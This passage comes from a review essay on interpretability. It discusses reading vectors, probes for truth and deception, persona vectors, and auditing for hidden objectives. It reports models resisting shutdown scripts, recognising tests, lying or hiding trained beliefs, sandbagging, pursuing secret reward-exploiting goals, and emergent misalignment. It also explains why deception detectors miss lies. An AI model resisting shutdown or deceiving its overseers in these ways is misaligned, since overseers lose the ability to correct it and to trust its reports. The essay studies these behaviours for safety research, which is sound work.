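| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The vectors contain information that the models' preferred answers don't reveal, although for the middle model they did little better than asking it directly. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reading a concept this way establishes only a neural correlate. They recommend following up with causal tests: steering, ablation, and restoring the activity after removing it.

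Researchers use much the same tests on circuits, so it is doubtful that representation engineering escapes reductionism. Representation engineering assumes that a concept such as honesty corresponds to an identifiable direction, that researchers can study this direction separately, that a word describes it correctly and that it will work on new inputs. These are the four claims of the reductionist assumption, with a direction in place of a neuron or circuit. Representation engineering does give up trying to explain how the network computes the direction and how later layers use it.

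Some population explanations in neuroscience depart further from reductionism. In one memory experiment, monkeys' neural activity varied in fewer independent ways when the animals made mistakes. A single neuron has no such property, so researchers can't attribute this explanation to particular neurons. A reading vector is much closer to an ordinary part, since researchers can add or remove it.

The argument from edge cases is also a stronger objection to representation engineering than to circuits, because a single vector compresses a model's behaviour far more than a circuit does. Tan and colleagues found that some steering vectors had the wrong effect on almost half of the inputs.

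### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering. Nanda has also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair made causal experiments hard to interpret. Most methods worked poorly on models that reason at length, use tools and act over many steps. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests and resisting shutdown. Researchers had made useful discoveries about these models with a very incomplete understanding of them.

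The team now starts with a practical goal and chooses a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that would show progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. Others later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

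The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better vector. The danger affected an entire set of tests, so it was hardly an edge case.

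The team concedes much of the complexity argument. They think networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made little progress on the long tail. They are willing to ignore it, or limit the harm it can do, and see how much they can achieve with the rest. Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But the team doesn't rule out that full reverse engineering could eventually work, and wants it to remain one bet among several.

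Gao objects that researchers who don't know why a fix works won't know when it is about to fail. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects deeper knowledge to be more useful for future systems that differ greatly from current ones, but admits that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scores best, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model.

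The Sonnet result supports both sides. A simple vector did something useful, and more elaborate methods had not done it better. But the DeepMind team notes that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case it could have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened, but a fuller understanding of the vector would help settle the question.

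### Explaining networks by how they learn

Another proposal is to explain networks by their data and training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, from April 2026, calls this emerging theory "learning mechanics". It would use mathematics to predict overall quantities, such as how performance changes during training, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. The paper points to five kinds of progress: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across many systems.

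Networks without nonlinear functions are among those that researchers can solve exactly. Suppose such a network learns a pattern of strength *s* by multiplying two weights, which start out equal and small. If *u* is their product, training in very small steps changes it at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

Learning is slow at first because *u* is small, speeds up as *u* grows, and stops when *u* reaches *s*. If *u* starts at 0.01, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 4 by time 0.75. At that point, a pattern of strength 1, with its own pair of weights, is only about 4% learned. It reaches the halfway point at time 2.3. The equation therefore predicts, without anyone examining the trained network, that the network learns stronger patterns first and learns each one rather suddenly.

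This theory is an alternative to explaining a behaviour by its parts because it answers a different question. It can explain why networks tend to learn one thing before another, or why many networks develop similar representations. It is much less suited to explaining why one model gives a strange answer to one prompt, since it is designed to describe averages rather than details. It would therefore miss many of the edge cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

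*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* treats learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability as complementary, comparing the first to physics and the second to biology. A theory of training could predict which structures interpretability researchers should expect, but the researchers would still have to find those structures in a particular model.

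## Whether deception, belief and character have internal correlates

Safety researchers would most like to find the structures behind lying, hidden goals and bad character, because a model that deceives well may give no sign of it in its outputs. These are harder to find than the structures behind modular addition, where the right answer is easy to check, because philosophers still disagree about what counts as a lie.

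### What a lie depends on

Four people might say "The bank closes at five" when it closes at four. Only one is lying, because she knows the right time and wants a rival to arrive late. Another has misremembered, a third is an actor speaking a line in a play, and the fourth is repeating a sentence in an English class.

The standard philosophical definitions, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reviews, explain why. Lying is asserting something without believing it to be true, and deceiving is intentionally causing someone to believe something false. The person who misremembered believes the statement. The actor and the student assert nothing, since everyone present knows they aren't claiming the sentence is true.

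Deception does not require a lie. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of the American perjury case *Bronston v. United States*. A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never held one himself.

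Successful deception depends on the speaker, the listener and the setting together, so no state inside the speaker is enough for it. A speaker who lies about when a bank closes may deceive a listener who doesn't know the closing time, but the same speaker in the same internal state would not deceive a listener who does. An internal state might still be enough for an attempt to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. On this definition, researchers need to find a belief and a goal.

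Researchers also need to distinguish attempts to deceive from behaviour that merely misleads. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect cannot stop this. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when threatened. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play may have learned that whining works, without knowing what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues are concerned with this last kind, and they warn that it may have little in common internally with the others.

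### Beliefs and goals inside a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding concepts in a network is not enough to show what the model believes. If the features for "war" and "start" are both active, the model might be representing that a war will start or that it won't. Even if researchers knew it was representing that a war will start, they would not know whether it believed this, wanted it or was only supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, a claim that can be true or false.

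Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods fall well short. Sparse autoencoders mostly give a list of active concepts without showing how they combine or what attitude the model takes. Probes can find whole propositions, but only those researchers thought to test for, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals.

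A feature's label can also misdescribe it. Anthropic researchers found a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered someone. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature might therefore mark a style of behaviour without the model having flattery as a goal.

According to Chalmers, most theories of what makes an internal state represent a particular thing appeal to information, use or both. A state carries information about something if the state reliably varies with that thing, and the system uses the state if it guides suitable behaviour. Researchers tested both in a network trained on the board game Othello. With a probe, they could determine from the activations whether a square held a black piece. When they changed the activations to indicate a white piece, the network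 chose moves that suited a white piece. Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents the board.

Some of a belief's content may depend on things outside the network. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the clear liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical makeup. People there would mean something different by "water", even if their brains matched ours. Chalmers thinks interpretability can handle this, either by taking the environment into account or by settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option is probably good enough for detecting lies.

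A more basic objection is that language models have no minds and so no beliefs. Chalmers replies that researchers can study looser versions of states like belief that don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat in some sense represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standards of correctness. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas other representations are judged by other standards. So to show that a network has beliefs, researchers need to show more than that one of its states represents something.

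Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this into four practical requirements:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually mark true statements as true, at least on simple topics the model ought to know about.
- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give the same verdict when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
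- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state in deciding what to write. Suppose it recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If an experimenter flips the state for "umbrellas keep people dry", the model should recommend something else.

Each requirement is a matter of degree, and none is sufficient alone. The uniformity requirement resembles the stability claim, and the use requirement is a causal test. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience. A model could track the truth with a different mechanism for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. They conclude that talk of beliefs would be much less helpful if no state met the requirements, though the model might still track the truth.

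### Probes for truth

Early truth probes were accurate but scored poorly on coherence. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and the probes performed well on subjects left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and added the word "not" to some of the test statements. The table gives accuracy across three layers, where guessing would get about 50%.

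| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training used the original versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other subject, so the probes could have learned what "not" does. A probe that ignored "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so if it were right about 82% of the originals, it would be right about only 18% of the negations. Before the extra training, scores were between 18% and chance on negated scientific facts, and close to chance on negated statements about companies. Even after the extra training, no score exceeded 63%, which suggests that the probes mostly detected something other than truth.

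Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more varied training data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can train only on statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A method from Burns and colleagues avoids labels by looking for a direction on which a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1:

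$$P(S) + P(\text{not } S) = 1$$

This requires coherence but not accuracy, and too many things satisfy it. For example, "most Westerners believe this" would satisfy it about as well as "this is true".

Later work answered some of these objections. Marks and Tegmark built new datasets that included negations, and showed that changing activations along their truth directions changed whether the model labeled statements true or false, which is evidence that the model uses those directions. However, the best direction still differed somewhat between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity.

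Berger tested whether truth probes trained on ordinary true and false statements also detect Bronston's kind of deception. Berger wrote three answers to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats described what African predators hunt. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of answer as false, first when given the answer alone and then with probes trained and tested on the question and answer together.

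| Model | Format | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer alone | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With question | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Answer alone | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | With question | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Answer alone | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | With question | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

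Berger concludes that truth probes have a blind spot, and the rows for answers alone support this. But a perfect truth probe would flag none of the misleading answers, because none of them is false. These probes flagged about half, and more when the input included the question, so they must also respond to something other than falsehood. That might be deceptiveness, or just the oddness of answering a question about hippos with a statement about predators.

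Smith and colleagues suggested that a detector of known falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception, a claim Berger disputes. But their proposal included asking the model follow-up questions and checking the answers. The lawyer could have asked Bronston again whether he personally had ever had an account. Bronston would then have had to lie, tell the truth or visibly avoid the question.

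### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, instructed a model to be honest or deceptive, then trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart using the model's activations. They set the threshold so that the probe would wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary chat responses. In a role-playing test, it caught 96% of the deceptive replies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens instead of from each response's average score. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. This is still far better than chance, but the probe would be hard to use alone, because if one reply in a thousand were deceptive, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

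Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can be sure which test replies are deceptive. One reason is that the behaviour may be a reflex. Someone can train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, but such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Second, the model may be playing a part. In one honesty test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who hides a security breach from the president, and it wrote stage directions about its own ramrod posture. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used also gives the model a character to play, so a probe that succeeds there may be detecting fiction.

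Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to drop the characters in the honesty test. Gemini may have believed that it was Qwen, in which case it wasn't lying.

The third problem affects a common way of labelling lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the instructions change.

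Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then tried to build better examples by training 13 of their own. One secretly believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, *allée*. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons in its private notes that it does and should deny this, and then denies it.

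The researchers kept only replies in which the hidden belief appeared in the model's written reasoning. They also checked that the beliefs affected new tasks. Models built on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the trained gender in 78% of unfamiliar situations where gender was relevant, compared with 60% for those built on an earlier Qwen model. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

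They compared these trained lies with lies that models told on instruction, using balanced accuracy. This metric averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged as lies, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

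Another language model that read the full reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Given one lie and one honest reply, Apollo's probe still scored the lie higher about 75% of the time, compared with 91% for lies the model was instructed to tell. Much of the failure therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. But someone monitoring a new model could not correct the threshold, because they would have no labelled lies to set it with.

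Apollo's probe did about as badly when Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to keep the same secret about gender, so training the models was not the only cause. The probe seems to have learned a kind of lying that doesn't include quietly denying knowledge. The probe that used the follow-up question scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so training probably did cause its poor performance on the trained models. More varied examples of deception didn't help Apollo's probe much overall. Its median score on instructed lies across the models tested went from 0.84 to 0.81, with scores rising for some models and falling for others.

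More encouragingly, Cooney and colleagues found that all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. More capable models may represent their own honesty more clearly, but the result covers only lies told on instruction.

### Traits of character

A character trait is a disposition to behave in a certain way across many situations, so a cruel person is still cruel while asleep. Chalmers makes a similar distinction for beliefs, in which a neural network's lasting dispositions would be in its weights and its currently active thoughts would be in its activations. A direction in activation space can therefore reflect a trait when it is active, but it is not the whole trait.

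Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in *Persona Vectors*. They had a language model write instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. They made a steering vector for each trait from the contrast between the resulting responses. Adding a trait's vector made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B show more of that trait.

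The vectors also tracked changes in character during further training. Chen and colleagues trained the models on flawed datasets and measured how far the activations moved along each vector. This movement correlated with the matching trait in the trained models' behaviour at between 0.76 and 0.97. But movement along one trait's vector also correlated with other traits, at between 0.34 and 0.86. Training on flawed data often makes several traits worse at once, so the vectors may partly measure a general decline in good behaviour.

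The best-known decline of this kind is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated why, using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training on several kinds of bad advice and bad code.

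After the narrow training, a few features had become more active, and the most influential was labelled the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also helped predict which models were misaligned. This suggests that the model already had a representation of a bad character and the narrow training made it act more like that character.

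This is among the best evidence that something as broad as character can have an identifiable internal cause. It meets the use requirement, and the feature's role can also be interpreted on text the researchers did not write. However, the researchers could compare two versions of one model and knew that one was misaligned. Someone auditing a single model would have to pick the right feature from a large dictionary without that comparison.

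*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) treats character as a space with many dimensions. Lu and colleagues collected activations while models played a wide range of characters, and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. Moving a model away from the assistant made it more likely to take on other identities. If this is right, some apparent traits may partly reflect how far the model has drifted from its usual role.

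Refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, has been a useful test of whether a trait has a single correlate. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction accounted for refusal in 13 open chat models. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions with separate effects on refusal, and whole regions of directions that affected it. These findings are compatible because an intervention along one direction can be enough to change a behaviour even if other directions also contribute. Similarly, in the network that kept two copies of a running total, raising either copy could change the answer.

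The number of directions also doesn't establish what they represent. Smith and colleagues note that models vary in whether they consider a request carefully or react to superficial cues. The same direction might carry the result of careful thought in one model and a reaction to a superficial cue in another.

### What a missing correlate shows

Suppose researchers search a model for signs of deception and find none. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to find deception if it was there. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a certain reply is a lie. Let *d* be the share of lies the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest replies it wrongly flags. If it stays silent, the probability becomes

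$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If a reply has a 10% chance of being a lie, that chance falls to about 3% when the reply isn't flagged by a detector that catches 73.2% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. With a detector that catches 5% of lies and has the same rate of false alarms, the chance falls only to 9.6%, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that the reply is honest. This second detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, the same as Apollo's probe on trained lies.

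Running the detector on a thousand replies does not necessarily help. If it misses one kind of lie because it was trained on another, it will probably miss that kind every time.

To measure *d*, researchers need models that are known to be lying. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can test their detectors only on lies that some other method has exposed, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

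Even a perfect search of a model's internals could fail to find a trait if its instances share no common mechanism. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored replies, some of which are deceptive. Nothing in the table would distinguish the deceptive replies from the rest. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent should prepare for these attacks, but the program may have no feature for them, because each one comes from a separate search through possible moves.

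In a model that plans by searching through possible actions, deception could be a real trait that helps people predict what the model does, without being localised in any particular part of the model. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, an internal representation is useful evidence of a belief, but the belief could exist without it.

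Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They are more hopeful about finding a common sign of complex deception in present models, because these models mostly have to write out a complicated plan in order to follow it. A reader can look for such plans in the text rather than in the neurons, though this may stop working as models become able to do more without writing it down.

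Inferring that a model is deceiving someone because a deception feature is active can also fail. The feature might be active because the model is reading a spy novel or checking an email for fraud. Its activity shows that the model is processing deception in some way, but researchers still have to find out whether the model is itself deceiving anyone.

### Proof and useful evidence

In the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to give high confidence that a very capable model is safe. Interpretability methods have errors of unknown size, and researchers cannot tell what they have overlooked. Nanda still thought interpretability was worth pursuing as one of several safeguards, and objected mainly to the idea that it was the only reliable way to find deception.

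Cooney and colleagues divide the question similarly, into a strong hope and a weak one. The strong hope is that detectors could support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". They consider this well out of reach. Even for detecting lies the model was instructed to tell, the best probe they tried on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable open models, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

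The weak hope is that detectors can help auditors decide where to look. A detector that responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically can still be useful for this, so a neural correlate is enough for an auditor. One reason not to rely on belief alone is that a model might pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it, and could then honestly deny having it.

Barez and colleagues also treat internal and behavioural evidence as complements. How much a second method adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. Two detectors that each miss 27% of lies will together miss about 7% if their mistakes are independent, but still 27% if they miss the same lies. A probe and a person reading the model's reasoning could easily miss the same lies if the probe learned from examples in which the model wrote about deceiving someone.

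The best test so far of several methods together is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal of exploiting the known biases of the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the goal. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

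The experiment supports the weak hope, but it cannot show how much interpretability contributed and how much came from the training data, which the successful teams could also search. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of a real model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is.

Researchers who found a mechanism for concealment would also have to decide what to do about it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes three hypothetical circuits that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one protects the home addresses of public figures, and one holds back a diagnosis to send a person with chest pain straight to emergency care. A detector might flag all three, but developers would want to remove only the first.
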